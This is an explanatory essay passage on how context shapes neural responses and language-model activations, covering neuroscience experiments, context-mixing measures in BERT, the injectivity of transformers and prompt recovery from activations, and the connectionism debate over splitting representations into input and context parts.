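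Nieus, D'Andrea and colleagues (2018), in *State-dependent representation of stimulus-evoked activity in high-density recordings of neural cultures*, recorded from networks of hippocampal neurons grown on chips with 4,096 electrodes. They stimulated each of five cultures at eight sites, 60 times per site. The cultures also produced bursts of activity on their own, and a stimulus that came within about half a second of a burst evoked a weaker and less precise response.

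In the first 100 milliseconds after a stimulus, the network's overall firing carried an average of 0.29 bits of information about which site was stimulated. Combined with the time since the last burst, it carried 0.44 bits. Both figures are low, since identifying one of eight equally likely sites takes 3 bits, and they come from a crude measure that ignores where in the network the firing occurred. But the time since the last burst carries no information about the site by itself, and knowing it still increased the information available from the firing by about half.

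Nieus and colleagues see two ways for a brain to cope with this. Networks could transmit information only in forms that stay the same when their state changes, or downstream areas could determine the state and interpret the activity accordingly. A downstream area receiving signals from one of these cultures could determine the state without an experimenter's records, because it would also have received the burst.

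In *State-Dependent Decoding Algorithms Improve the Performance of a Bidirectional BMI in Anesthetized Rats*, De Feo, Boi and colleagues (2017) tested a decoder with this kind of access. They used a brain-machine interface, a device that here both read from the brain and sent signals to it, to steer a simulated object to a target in the middle of a square. The device stimulated the rat's sensory cortex with one of four electrical patterns, depending on which quarter of the square the object was in. A decoder then tried to recover the pattern from the response of typically 10 to 15 neurons in the motor cortex, and used the answer to push the object.

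De Feo and colleagues ran the same decoding algorithm with different inputs. One version received only the activity after the stimulus, while others also received the activity before it, either as an average or as a detailed time course. Decoding with the time course extracted 22 percent more information, and the device steered the object better. The earlier activity came from the same neurons, so any area that receives their signals also receives this activity, though the area would have to retain it until the response arrived.

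The gain varies a lot between experiments. Panzeri and colleagues cite work by Safaai and colleagues in which correcting for ongoing cortical activity raised the information about a sensory stimulus by 40 percent. The increase was 70 percent when the correction also included the activity of brainstem cells that release norepinephrine, a chemical that alters the state of the cortex. A downstream area would need some signal from those cells, or from their effects, to recover as much information.

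In at least one case, real downstream areas seem not to correct for the state, or not completely. Zylbertal, Bianco and Thirumalai (2023), in *Recurrent network interactions explain tectal response variability and experience-dependent behavior*, studied the optic tectum in zebrafish larvae, the same structure that drives a frog to snap at small dark spots. After a group of tectal neurons fired in a burst, they were less active for tens of seconds. Their model used the network's recent activity to estimate how excitable each neuron was, and the estimates explained part of the variation in responses to prey-like stimuli.

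The model also predicted how the larvae's attempts to catch prey would decline when such stimuli kept appearing. Weaker tectal responses went with less hunting, which wouldn't have happened if the areas that start a hunt had fully corrected for the state of the tectum. A spot that keeps appearing but never becomes a meal may not be worth chasing. If so, the tectal response is more useful to the fish when it also reflects earlier context.

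### Separate directions for a sound and its memory

A downstream area wouldn't have to correct for context if the activity it received kept context separate from the current input. Libby and Buschman (2021), in *Rotational Dynamics Reduce Interference Between Sensory and Memory Representations*, found this kind of separation when they recorded from neurons in the auditory cortex of mice that were implicitly learning sequences of sounds. The neurons' combined activity varied with the current sound along one direction and with the memory of recent sounds along a perpendicular direction.

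Two types of neuron produced this arrangement. "Stable" neurons kept their preferences, so a neuron that fired more for sound A than for sound B while the sound was playing also fired more for A when the sound was a memory. "Switching" neurons reversed their preferences. Quanta Magazine's *The Brain Rotates Memories to Save Them From New Sensations* (2021) reports that the two types together were enough to rotate a sound's pattern into its memory pattern. In Libby and Buschman's simulations, this rotation took fewer neurons and less energy than the alternatives.

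One neuron of each type is enough to show how the rotation helps. Let s be 1 if the current sound is A and −1 if it is B, and let m be the same for the previous sound. The stable neuron's response, relative to its average firing, is s + m, and the switching neuron's is s − m.

| Current sound, s | Previous sound, m | Stable neuron | Switching neuron | Half their sum | Half their difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
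| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Both neurons vary with context. A downstream cell connected only to the stable neuron receives 0 for both "A after B" and "B after A". But a cell that adds the two neurons' responses recovers the current sound in every row, with no information about the previous one, and a cell that subtracts one response from the other recovers the previous sound.

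The table is based on the assumption that the effects of the two sounds add up, but in the cats the effects of letters did not. In the mice, the sensory direction also carried context. Libby and Buschman found that an unexpected sound could overwrite the sensory trace of earlier sounds, while the memory of those sounds persisted in the other direction.

*Overcoming sensory-memory interference in working memory circuits* (Zahorodnii, Mendoza-Halliday and colleagues, 2025) examines how recurrent networks protect a memory from new input, comparing both hand-designed and trained networks with neural data. A related conference paper, *Overcoming sensory-memory interference in artificial and biological neural networks* (2024), concludes that recurrent networks can do this by combining static and dynamic codes. A downstream cell with fixed weights could read a static code at any time, but a dynamic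 code changes over time, so the cell would have the same difficulty as the readouts in the cat experiment.

### Do changing patterns represent anything?

Some neuroscientists take a response's dependence on context as a reason to deny that it represents the input. Skarda and Freeman (1987) studied the olfactory bulb, which processes smells, and found that the activity patterns that accompanied odours changed with learning. They concluded that the patterns do not represent odours.

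Whether that follows depends on what the rest of the brain does with the patterns. Suppose the pattern for the smell of bananas changes from P to Q when an animal learns something new. If the areas that receive the pattern treat Q exactly as they treated P, the bulb has only changed its label for the smell. If they treat Q differently, in a way that suits what the animal has learned, the pattern may represent what the smell means to the animal, and Skarda and Freeman would be right that it doesn't represent the odour as such. Recordings from the bulb alone can't distinguish these possibilities. Either way, a researcher who made a list of patterns before the learning couldn't use it afterwards.

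Brette (2019) argues that the word "coding" hides how a neuron's response depends on context. The claim that a neuron codes for the orientation of a bar usually comes from an experiment that varied the orientation and held other conditions fixed. The claim leaves out those conditions, which may not hold when the animal is doing something else.

Brette (2015), in *Philosophy of the Spike*, objects that describing neural activity as a code takes the view of an outside observer, who can compare the activity with the stimulus. He points out that blood oxygen in the visual cortex varies with the orientation of a bar, much as neural firing does. An observer could decode the orientation from blood oxygen, but we wouldn't conclude that the brain computes with it. Brette asks whether the thing that varies with the stimulus has a causal role in what the brain does next.

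A downstream area may be able to interpret these responses much better than these criticisms suggest. It may share the context, as the decoders in the rat study did, or it may read a direction in which context makes little difference, as a cell in the mouse cortex could. Some of Brette's own evidence supports this. He cites experiments in which a neuron in a slice of brain tissue, away from its active network, responded to the same injected current with almost the same spikes each time. He also cites recordings from visual cortex in which the activity of other neurons on the same trial predicted much of a neuron's deviation from its average response. A cell that receives signals from many of those neurons has at least some of the information it needs to correct for the network's state.

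This reply refutes the claim that responses that depend on context can't be representations. It doesn't answer Brette's question about causes, because a downstream area that could make the correction may not do so. The evidence from crickets and zebrafish comes closer to answering it, since the animals' behaviour varied along with their neural responses, but it is still correlational.

### Changes over days

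The change that Skarda and Freeman found came from learning, which is different from the effect of one letter on the response to the next. In the formula for a recurrent network, h(t) = f(h(t−1), x(t)), the previous letter affects h(t−1), the network's state when the new letter arrives. Learning changes f, so the same letters in the same order would produce a different response.

The rule relating stimulus to response can also change when the animal isn't obviously learning anything. Neurons' responses to a stimulus can change slowly, over days or weeks, while the stimulus and the animal's behaviour stay the same. Neuroscientists call this "representational drift". Drift is a bigger problem for a downstream area than recent input is. The area received the previous stimulus through the same neurons a moment ago, but the last few seconds of activity may not contain any information about how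 the rule has changed since last week. The area would have to keep adjusting its own connections or rely on directions in the neurons' activity that drift doesn't change.

A long enough experiment can mix up the two kinds of change. Nikolić and colleagues compared the first trials of a recording with the last and found similar average firing rates, so the cats' long-lasting responses had not built up through repetition. In the rat study, the neurons' responses to the stimuli rose by an average of about 20 percent over sessions of 20 to 60 minutes. De Feo and colleagues treat this rise as one more source of state dependence that a decoder could discount. That is reasonable for a change over minutes if the activity before each stimulus shifts along with the response, but a decoder used over many days might need retraining.

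A language model's weights stay fixed in ordinary use, so it has no equivalent of drift. If the activation at "bank" differs between two sentences, the difference comes from the earlier text. Further training changes the weights, so a probe that worked before may fail afterward, even on identical text.

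## How much of the input can be recovered, and does recovery prove representation?

Researchers can record every number that a language model computes, whereas they can't record everything that affects a brain's next response. They can ask how much of the activation at "bank" comes from "bank" and how much from "rowed", and whether someone with only the activation could work out the text. They have found that the current token often contributes only a small part of its own activation, and that someone with the activation could in principle recover the whole text.

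### Measuring the mixture

Attention weights alone don't show how much of a token survives a layer. Each weight is the fraction that a head gives to one position when it updates another. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, calculated that BERT's heads give an average of 97.1 percent of their weight to other tokens. More of a token can survive than the remaining 2.9 percent, because the weights leave out the token's own vector, which the residual stream carries forward and to which a head only adds something. The weights also leave out the length of the vectors, and a head can give a large weight to a vector that is close to zero. Brunner and colleagues also proved that when a sequence has more tokens than a head has dimensions (64 in BERT), infinitely many patterns of attention can produce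 exactly the same output.

Brunner and colleagues therefore used gradients, which measure how strongly the vector at some position in a later layer responds to an infinitely small change in one token's input vector. They defined a token's contribution as the size of its gradient divided by the sum of the gradient sizes for all tokens in the sequence.

The one-number network h(t) = a · h(t−1) + x(t) illustrates such a figure. After three inputs, its state is a² · x(1) + a · x(2) + x(3), so the gradients with respect to the inputs are a², a and 1. With a = 0.9, the current input contributes 1 out of a total of 2.71, or 37 percent. With a = 0.5, it contributes 57 percent. As the sequence gets longer, these shares fall towards 10 and 50 percent.

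In BERT, the median contribution of a token to the vector at its own position was 30.6 percent after layer 1, 14.4 percent after layer 6 and 10.7 percent after layer 12, the last. In the last two layers, about 30 percent of vectors received a larger contribution from some other token than from their own.

Brunner and colleagues also tested whether they could tell which token a vector belonged to. They trained a linear map to predict the input vector at each position from the last-layer vector there, then chose the token in the sentence whose input vector was closest in angle to the prediction. They identified 93 percent of tokens correctly. Choosing among the roughly 58 tokens of a sentence is much easier than choosing from a whole vocabulary. The input vectors also included information about position, which may have helped, although Brunner and colleagues cite evidence that BERT discards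 much of this information after the third layer.

A contribution of 10.7 percent is compatible with an accuracy of 93 percent, because an input that contributes little can still be easy to recover. Suppose a state consists of two numbers, the current input and 100 times the sum of the earlier inputs. After three inputs, the current one contributes about 0.5 percent by the gradient measure (1 part in 201), but it can still be read directly from the first number.

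The linear map likewise used little of the context. Brunner and colleagues tested it on sentences held out of its training, so a single rule recovered most tokens in contexts that were new to it. This is evidence against the sceptic's premise that no pattern in a context-mixing network corresponds to an input in the same way in every context. A map trained on the right layer also worked at other depths. One trained on layer 1 identified fewer than 70 percent of tokens in the last two layers, but one trained on the last layer did even better on most of the earlier ones. A component with fixed weights could therefore recover most tokens at any depth of BERT, though nobody has used this method to show that BERT contains such a component.

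### Why the measures disagree

Kobayashi and colleagues wanted a measure that included the token's own vector. They showed that the output of an attention block, together with the residual connection and normalization, splits exactly into a sum of vectors, one from each position, plus a constant. For each position i, they compared the part that came from i itself with the sum of the parts that came from elsewhere:

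context-mixing ratio = length of context part / (length of context part + length of own part)

In BERT this ratio averaged 18.8 percent but ranged from 1.3 to 61.3 percent for individual tokens. In RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, it averaged 16.2 percent. On this measure, a typical block preserves much more than it mixes in. Brunner and colleagues, however, found that the current token's contribution was already below a third after one layer.

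Some of this gap comes from how the two groups add up contributions. Brunner and colleagues measure each token's contribution separately and then add the sizes. Kobayashi and colleagues add the context vectors before measuring the length, so vectors that point in different directions give a total smaller than the sum of their lengths. Suppose the token's own part has a length of 1 and each of 57 context parts has a length of 0.1, all at right angles to one another. The context lengths add up to 5.7, which leaves the token with 15 percent of the total. The combined context vector has a length of only about 0.75, which leaves the token with 57 percent.

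The ratio is also calculated separately at each layer, and it counts everything that arrives at a position as the token's own. If each of 12 layers preserved 81.2 percent of what it received, about 8 percent of the original would remain, which is not far from the 10.7 percent that Brunner and colleagues measured. The comparison is rough because lengths don't combine like percentages and Kobayashi and colleagues left the MLPs out of their analysis.

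*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) objects to the ratio because the vector that a residual connection carries already contains context from earlier layers. It proposes a different measure, value zeroing. When a head updates position i, it combines a "value" vector from each position according to the attention weights. To measure how much position i takes from position j, the experimenter replaces j's value vector with zeros, leaves the attention weights unchanged, and runs the rest of the layer, including the MLP. The score is the difference in angle between the new and original outputs at i.

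The paper compares these measures on sentences where one cue word determines the correct grammatical form. In "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", BERT has to predict "do" or "does", and only "pictures" shows which is right. BERT usually predicted the correct form, so it must have used the cue word. Value zeroing assigned substantial importance to cue words like "pictures" throughout the network. Raw attention weights identified the cue words less well than random scores did. Kobayashi and colleagues' measure suggested that BERT hardly used them.

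Gradient methods identified the cue words only in the early layers, although a probe could more easily read singular or plural from the masked position in later layers. These methods measured each token's effect on BERT's final answer, so they differ slightly from the measure Brunner and colleagues used. Value zeroing also best predicted which words would affect the answer if deleted, but the correlation was only 0.26, or 0.31 after further training on the task. A high score on any of these measures is therefore weak evidence about what the model relies on.

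Researchers also disagree about whether a vector's length is a good measure of its contribution. In *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) argue that length is misleading because a long vector can point away from the final output and a few dimensions with unusually large values dominate the calculation. They instead count a contribution as large when it lies close to the output. They accept, however, that the strength of the residual connection partly explains why tokens remain identifiable despite the mixing.

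The measures disagree mainly because they measure different things. A gradient measures the effect of a small change to an original input. The context-mixing ratio divides up the output of one block without changing anything. Value zeroing removes one source of information from one layer. None of these is the true amount of context in an activation, so anyone who claims that an activation is "mostly" its own token needs to specify the measure.

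In speech, context can supply information that the current input lacks. In French, "livre" (book) and "livres" (books) sound identical, so a system that transcribes "elle a perdu les livres" has to get the plural from "les". *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) applied value zeroing and other measures to 1,000 recordings of this kind. In models with only an encoder, the part that processes the sound, the cue word contributed to the activations at the ambiguous word, especially in the middle layers. In models that also have a decoder, which writes the text, most of this contribution occurred in the decoder. A plural reading taken from the encoder's activations at "livres" would therefore be correct about the word, but it would come from "les" rather than from the sound of "livres".

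BERT may preserve its tokens more than other models do. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that it is trained to fill in masked words and that, for the many words that aren't masked, the right answer is usually the word itself. Most current chatbots use decoder-only models, which are trained to predict the next token from the ones so far, so their training does less to encourage keeping the current token intact.

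Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, took a related measurement in decoder-only models from the Llama-3 and Qwen families. He divided the distance between two prompts' final activations by the number of positions at which the prompts differed, and looked at the one percent of pairs with the lowest values. For these pairs, the activation moved less per changed token when the prompts were longer, especially in the larger models. This shows that a token can make less difference in a longer text, but it does not measure the current token's share.

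### Can two prompts produce the same activation?

In *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that the mapping from prompts to the final activation at the last position in a decoder-only model is, with probability one, injective, meaning that different prompts always produce different activations. This holds even though many steps in a transformer discard information when considered alone. For example, normalization removes a vector's original scale, and attention averages many vectors into one.

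The proof holds the prompts fixed and varies the weights. In the one-number network, for example, the inputs 1, 1, 0 lead to the state a² + a, and the inputs 0, 0, 1 lead to the state 1. For positive a, these states are equal only when a² + a = 1, where a is about 0.618. If you picked a at random between 0 and 1, the chance of getting exactly that value would be zero. There are only 28 pairs of three-input histories, and each pair leads to the same state for at most two values of a, so a random a would almost certainly give every history a different state.

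Nikolaou and colleagues extended this reasoning to transformers in three steps.

1. They showed that the activation is a real-analytic function of the weights. Near any point, such a function equals a convergent power series. Polynomials and exponentials are real-analytic, and so are the sums, products, quotients and compositions that make up a transformer, as long as nothing divides by zero.

2. They took two different prompts and considered the squared distance between their final activations, which is again real-analytic in the weights. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, meaning a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. To rule out "zero everywhere", it is enough to find one setting of the weights that separates the prompts. If the prompts differ in their last token, one can switch off everything except the embeddings.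 If they differ earlier, one can set a head at the last position to attend almost entirely to the first token where they differ. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the bad weights for all pairs together still have measure zero. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution will almost surely not be among them.

3. Training might still push the weights into the bad set. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that a step of gradient descent is itself a real-analytic map and that, except on a set of measure zero, it is locally reversible. It can stretch or bend a region of possible weights, but it cannot flatten a region with volume into a set without any. Training can therefore continue for any finite number of steps without producing a collision, with probability one.

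The proof requires a finite vocabulary and context length, at least one attention head per block, certain smooth activation functions, random starting weights from a distribution with a density, and gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1. A person could still build a model with collisions by hand, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding. Von Strauss adds that this kind of proof doesn't cover common practices such as clipping gradients or training at low precision.

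The theorem covers only the last position. But in a causal model later tokens don't affect earlier positions, so the activation at any position is the same as if the prompt had ended there. The final-layer activation at "bank" therefore identifies the entire text up to and including "bank". Von Strauss extended the argument to intermediate layers, showing that for each layer, either some pair of prompts has the same activation whatever the weights are, or almost all weights give every prompt a different activation.

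Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models, including GPT-2 and members of the Gemma and Llama families. They took 100,000 prompts from sources such as Wikipedia and computer code, compared about 5 billion pairs of last-position activations, and found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last, while the threshold for a collision was 0.000001. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations, added every possible next token to each, and again found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model. These searches covered a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, so the general claim depends on the proof.

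### How much rounding the activations can take

The theorem assumes that activations are real numbers with unlimited decimal places, but computers store them with limited precision. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, which at 16 bits each makes 65,536 bits. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so specifying a token takes nearly 17 bits. For prompts longer than about 3,900 tokens, there are more possible prompts than possible activations, so some prompts must produce the same activation. Current models accept much longer prompts. Nearly all possible prompts of this length are gibberish, which is one reason a search among real texts might never find two with the same activation.

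Von Strauss measured how far apart activations are, using the margin of a set of prompts, which is the distance between their two closest activations. He proves that the activations stay distinct if each moves by less than half the margin. For example, two activations 0.02 apart can't meet if each moves by less than 0.01, but they could meet at the midpoint if each can move farther.

He then ran trained models on about 100,000 texts and rounded their activations. With 8 bits per number (about 256 levels), he found no collisions. With 4 bits (about 16 levels), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers. He set the levels in each layer by the single largest value, so a few unusually large values would make the rounding coarser than necessary.

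Nikolaou and colleagues also used 4-bit numbers and found no collisions, but they rounded the models' weights, which still leaves the activations at a finer resolution. Von Strauss rounded the activations themselves, which by design gives many different vectors the same value.

### Recovering the text

Injectivity means that only one prompt can produce a given activation, but it doesn't provide a practical way to find that prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues devised a procedure, SIPIT, that recovers the prompt from the activations at every position of one layer. It starts at the first position, where the activation depends only on the first token, and runs the model on one vocabulary token after another until the result matches the recorded activation. It then finds the second token the same way, placing each candidate after the recovered first token, and continues to the end of the prompt.

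For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of V, the procedure takes at most T × V trials, whereas searching through all prompts of that length could take V to the power of T. It uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order took more than an hour. Nikolaou and colleagues leave it to future work to find an efficient way to recover a prompt from the last activation alone.

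The difference affects what the recovery shows, because by the time SIPIT reaches "bank", it has already recovered "she rowed to the" and has a complete copy of the model. It only has to find the token that, added to that known context, would produce the recorded activation. In Dretske's terms, the procedure's background knowledge k includes the whole context. We can likewise recover the current input of the one-number network by subtracting the previous state's contribution, however heavily the network weights the context.

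Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied a variant in which recovery can fail. They also used the last-layer activations of GPT-2 Small at every position, with 10-token prompts. For each position, they adjusted an artificial input vector until the model's output came close to the recorded activation, then looked for a real token near that vector. They recovered 66.9 percent of prompts exactly when they tested up to 2,000 nearby tokens, and 97.5 percent with 10,000 candidates and more adjustment steps. SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts on which they compared the two methods.

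Most of the failures involved very common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma. Their embeddings lie close together, so a small error in the artificial vector was enough to select the wrong token. Names, technical terms and digits were much easier to recover. The activations contained the information needed to identify both kinds of token, but the search sometimes failed to find the right one, so these failures don't show that GPT-2 represents "the" less well than a digit. One wrong token also disrupted the recovery of everything after it, because the method then compared activations against the wrong context.

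Nikolaou and colleagues argue that anyone who stores or transmits these activations is in effect handling the user's text and should have the same legal duties. That seems right, because an attacker can use any decoder that works. They also argue that injectivity gives research with probes a sound foundation, since a probe's failure can't mean that the information is missing. That is fair, at least where rounding isn't a problem, but injectivity also makes a probe's success less informative.

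### From recoverable to represented

The one-number network with a = 0.9 is a good test of the claim that an activation represents whatever can be recovered from it. The network mixes its inputs so heavily that no threshold always identifies the current one, yet every input can still be recovered from the activation.

To see that it never loses any, take two different histories of the same length and subtract one final state from the other. The result is a sum of powers of a, each multiplied by 1, 0 or −1. If the histories collided, this sum would be zero, and a would be the root of a polynomial whose first and last non-zero coefficients are both 1 or −1. By the rational root theorem, a fraction in lowest terms can be a root only if its numerator divides the last of these coefficients and its denominator divides the first. The only such fractions are 1 and −1. Since 0.9 is 9/10, the two histories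 can't collide. (The colliding value of about 0.618 is irrational, so the theorem doesn't exclude it.)

So with a = 0.9, the state identifies every input, however many there have been. But the states soon become crowded. There are 1,048,576 possible histories of 20 inputs, and all of their final states lie between 0 and about 8.784. The average gap between neighbouring states is about 0.0000084, so at least two histories must end in states less than 0.00001 apart. If you rounded the states to four decimal places, about twelve histories on average would share each available value.

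Histories with different current inputs can also end in nearly the same state. For example, a history of 20 inputs with 1s only in the first, eleventh and thirteenth places has a current input of 0 and a final state of about 1.0008. A history of nineteen 0s followed by a 1 ends at exactly 1. A reader with an error of 0.001 can't distinguish these two states, although the theorem about collisions applies to both histories.

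More cut-offs would help a reader without such errors, but the number it needs grows quickly. Identifying the current input from the state alone takes three cut-offs after three inputs, five after four inputs and eleven after five inputs. Such a reader must be more complicated than the network it reads.

The argument also gives no reason to single out the current input, because recovery requires only that a state carry information. Histories of 20 binary inputs have 2 to the power of 1,048,576 different yes-or-no properties, such as whether the number of 1s is prime, and someone with a table matching states to answers could recover any of them.

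The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues also applies to a transformer with random weights, before any training. That model's activations identify the prompt just as surely as a trained model's do, although it has learned nothing about language. On accounts like Dretske's or Shea's, where content depends on what a state is for or how it helps the system succeed, the random model's activations don't yet represent words. Injectivity therefore can't be what makes the trained model's activations represent them.

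Recovery is compatible with almost any claim about representation. Someone can accept the theorem and think that the activation at "bank" represents the token, the riverbank, the whole sentence or none of these.

### Usable information

Baker and colleagues' intermediate standard requires information to be in a format that the system could read. One can measure this by choosing a limited family of decoders, such as all linear ones, and finding how much the best of them reduces uncertainty about a property when given the activation. This reduction, measured in bits, is the property's usable information.

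Suppose the decoder for the one-number network is a single threshold, and all eight histories of three inputs are equally likely. Before the decoder reads the state, the uncertainty about whether the current input is 0 or 1 is 1 bit. With a = 0.5, a threshold at 1 removes all of that uncertainty. With a = 0.9, the three histories below the same threshold all end in 0, but of the five at or above it, four end in 1 and one ends in 0. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.45 bits, so the usable information is 0.55 bits. No other threshold does better. An unlimited decoder would recover the full bit from both networks.

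Ordinary information can't increase as a network processes an activation, but usable information can. After the inputs 1, 1, 0, the network with a = 0.9 is in state 1.71, which a threshold at 1 misreads. If a later stage also has the previous state, 1.9, it can compute 1.71 − 0.9 × 1.9 = 0, and the same threshold then gives the right answer. The two states already contained this information about the current input, and the later stage only put it in a form that a simple reader can use.

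Probes can get different results from different layers of an injective model because the information may be easier to extract from some layers than from others. If the activation in every layer identifies the whole prompt, the layers can't differ in how much ordinary information they carry about it. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* reports a measurement of how easy information is to extract from BERT, which the theorem doesn't cover because BERT is not a decoder-only model. The method counts the bits needed to transmit the correct labels, singular or plural, to a receiver that has the activations and learns to predict the labels as they arrive. After BERT was trained further on the task, the receiver needed about half as many bits with activations from one layer as it would have needed otherwise, and about 41 percent as many with activations from the next layer.

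The result depends on which decoders are allowed, and that choice should depend on how the network works. Attention heads and MLPs begin by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix, so a linear decoder is a reasonable model of what a single component can pick out. It is too weak a model of all the remaining layers together, while a decoder that contains a copy of the entire network, as SIPIT does, is much too strong a model of any one component. The linear map of Brunner and colleagues is closer to the right strength, and their result suggests that the token's identity is usable information in BERT. However, the map was only tested on choosing among tokens within a sentence, and the result needs the same controls as any other probe.

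Usable information can also be higher for a property that has no special connection to the current input. The table compares two properties of the same three-input histories, again using a single threshold as the decoder.

| Property | Usable information, a = 0.5 | Usable information, a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| The current input is 1 | 1 bit | 0.55 bits |
| At least two of the three inputs are 1s | 0.55 bits | 1 bit |

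With a = 0.9, the inputs count almost equally towards the state. Every history with two or more 1s ends at 1.71 or above, and every other history ends at 1 or below, so a threshold at 1.5 always identifies the majority. With a = 0.5, the current input counts for much more than the earlier ones, and no threshold identifies the majority. Both networks carry complete information about the current input and the majority, but a simple reader would do best to treat the state as an indicator of the current input when a = 0.5 and as a tally when a = 0.9.

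## Can an activation be split into an input part and a context part?

A threshold gives wrong readings for the a = 0.9 network because earlier inputs also contribute to the activation. One remedy is to remove their contribution. If we could divide an activation into a part due to the current input and a part due to the context, we could say that the input part represents the input. Cognitive scientists and philosophers argued about such divisions in the 1980s, long before anyone tried them on language models.

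### Coffee in the context of a cup

Connectionists modelled the mind with networks of simple units, in which a thought was a pattern of activity across many units. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn objected that the same parts recur in different thoughts. Anyone who can think that Jack loves Jill can also think that Jill loves Jack. This is easy to explain if the two thoughts contain the same parts in a different order, but a pattern of activity has no obvious parts.

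In *Proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), Smolensky described a method for finding the two parts, which he credited to Pylyshyn. It subtracts the pattern for a cup without coffee from the pattern for a cup with coffee. If the network has units for features such as "upright container with a handle", "hot liquid", "burnt odor" and "brown liquid contacting porcelain", the subtraction removes the container and leaves the other three. Smolensky accepted that this remainder represents coffee only in the context of a cup. Doing the same subtraction with a can or a man instead of a cup would leave a different pattern.

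The unit for brown liquid contacting porcelain is active only when coffee and cup occur together, so it belongs to neither alone. Smolensky subtracts the pattern for a cup without coffee from the pattern for a cup with coffee, which assigns this unit to the coffee. Subtracting the pattern for coffee without a cup instead would assign it to the cup, so the split depends on which pattern we subtract.

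Smolensky didn't need the coffee part to be identical every time. The coffee patterns from different contexts resemble one another, and he thought that what they share explains why the network processes them similarly. Elman found such a resemblance in a network he had trained to predict the next word of short sentences. The hidden states for different occurrences of "boy" were closer to one another than to the states for other words, but they also formed smaller groups by the word's position in the sentence. The a = 0.5 network has the same organisation on a small scale, since its states after a 1 differ by context but all lie above its states after a 0.

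Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, rejected Smolensky's solution. Aydede, in *Language of Thought*, quotes their condition that one expression is a classical constituent of another only if the first actually occurs whenever the second does. For example, the word "Jack" is on the page whenever the sentence "Jack loves Jill" is. But once a network has combined a vector for Jack with other vectors, the vector for Jack may not occur anywhere in the result. Fodor and McLaughlin inferred that it then couldn't have any effects, since something absent can't cause anything. Aydede was unconvinced because they offered little argument for this beyond asking how else a network could respond to structure. In 1997, he considered the matter an open empirical question.

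Smolensky's kind of split therefore requires only that the activations at "bank" have something in common that later layers can respond to, whereas Fodor and McLaughlin require the same part to be present in all of them and to produce effects itself. The lamp that lights whenever the state of the a = 0.5 network reaches 1 meets Smolensky's requirement. It is less clear that it meets Fodor and McLaughlin's, because a state of 1.25 doesn't contain a 1 any more obviously than it contains a 0.75.

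### When subtraction gives the exact input

For the one-number network, the subtraction that recovers the current input is itself an exact split:

x(t) = h(t) − a · h(t−1)

We can split an activation into an input part and a context part only if we know the previous state. Given only the state 1.71, we can't tell by arithmetic alone whether it is 1 plus 0.71 or 0 plus 1.71.

Fodor and McLaughlin raised the same difficulty about vectors in general, since any vector can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways. Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, replied that "Jack loves Jill" can also be cut into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". A system that reads sentences avoids those cuts because it is built to treat spaces as boundaries, and a network could likewise be built to make only the right cuts. In the a = 0.9 network, for example, two earlier inputs can contribute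 only 0, 0.81, 0.9 or 1.71 to the third state. If that state is 1.71, the current input must be 0, because an input of 1 would require the earlier inputs to contribute 0.71. Knowing the possible contributions can therefore make it unnecessary to know the previous state. After a long history, though, the possible states are so close together that a tiny error could make the wrong split look right.

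The cats' responses to pairs of letters failed what is in fact a general test for whether any additive split exists. Take two inputs, x and x′, and two contexts, c and c′, and record the activation s for each of the four combinations. If every activation is an input part plus a context part, then

s(x, c) + s(x′, c′) = s(x, c′) + s(x′, c)

One could apply this test to a language model by running the model on "bank" and "shore" after each of two openings, such as "she rowed to the" and "she walked along the".

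A product of input and context can't be split into a sum of an input part and a context part. If s = x · c, the difference between the two sides of the equation is (x − x′)(c − c′), which is zero only if the two inputs or the two contexts are the same. The model in which a brain state scales the response to a stimulus contains such a product. With the numbers used earlier, the weak and strong stimuli produce 6 and 11 in the excitable state, and 3 and 6 in the sluggish one. The weak response in the excitable state and the strong response in the sluggish state add up to 12, while the other two add up to 14.

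Someone who knows the context can still recover the input from a product by dividing. If all the numbers are positive, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so whether a state splits additively depends partly on the scale of measurement. The hardest case is when the input and the context are each 1 or −1. Their product shows only whether they match, which is the exclusive-or again. If the two contexts are equally common, averaging over them gives 0 for either input, so this method finds no input part and the whole state is interaction.

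A network can avoid this loss by keeping more products. Smolensky's *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* describes units that each multiply one feature of a variable by one feature of its value. Guarini explains that the network multiplies every number in the vector for Jack by every number in a vector for the role of subject, does the same for the verb and the object, and adds the results.

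Suppose the input is (1, 2) and the context is (3, 1). The four products are (3, 1, 6, 2), which doesn't contain the pair (1, 2). But a unit with weights set for this context can multiply the first two products by 3 and 1, add the results to get 10, and divide by 3² + 1² = 10, which gives 1. The same steps on the last two products give 2. The input affects this unit without being present in the way Fodor and McLaughlin demanded. However, the weights suit only that context. If the context were (1, −3), the products would be (1, −3, 2, −6), and the same weights would give 0 and 0.

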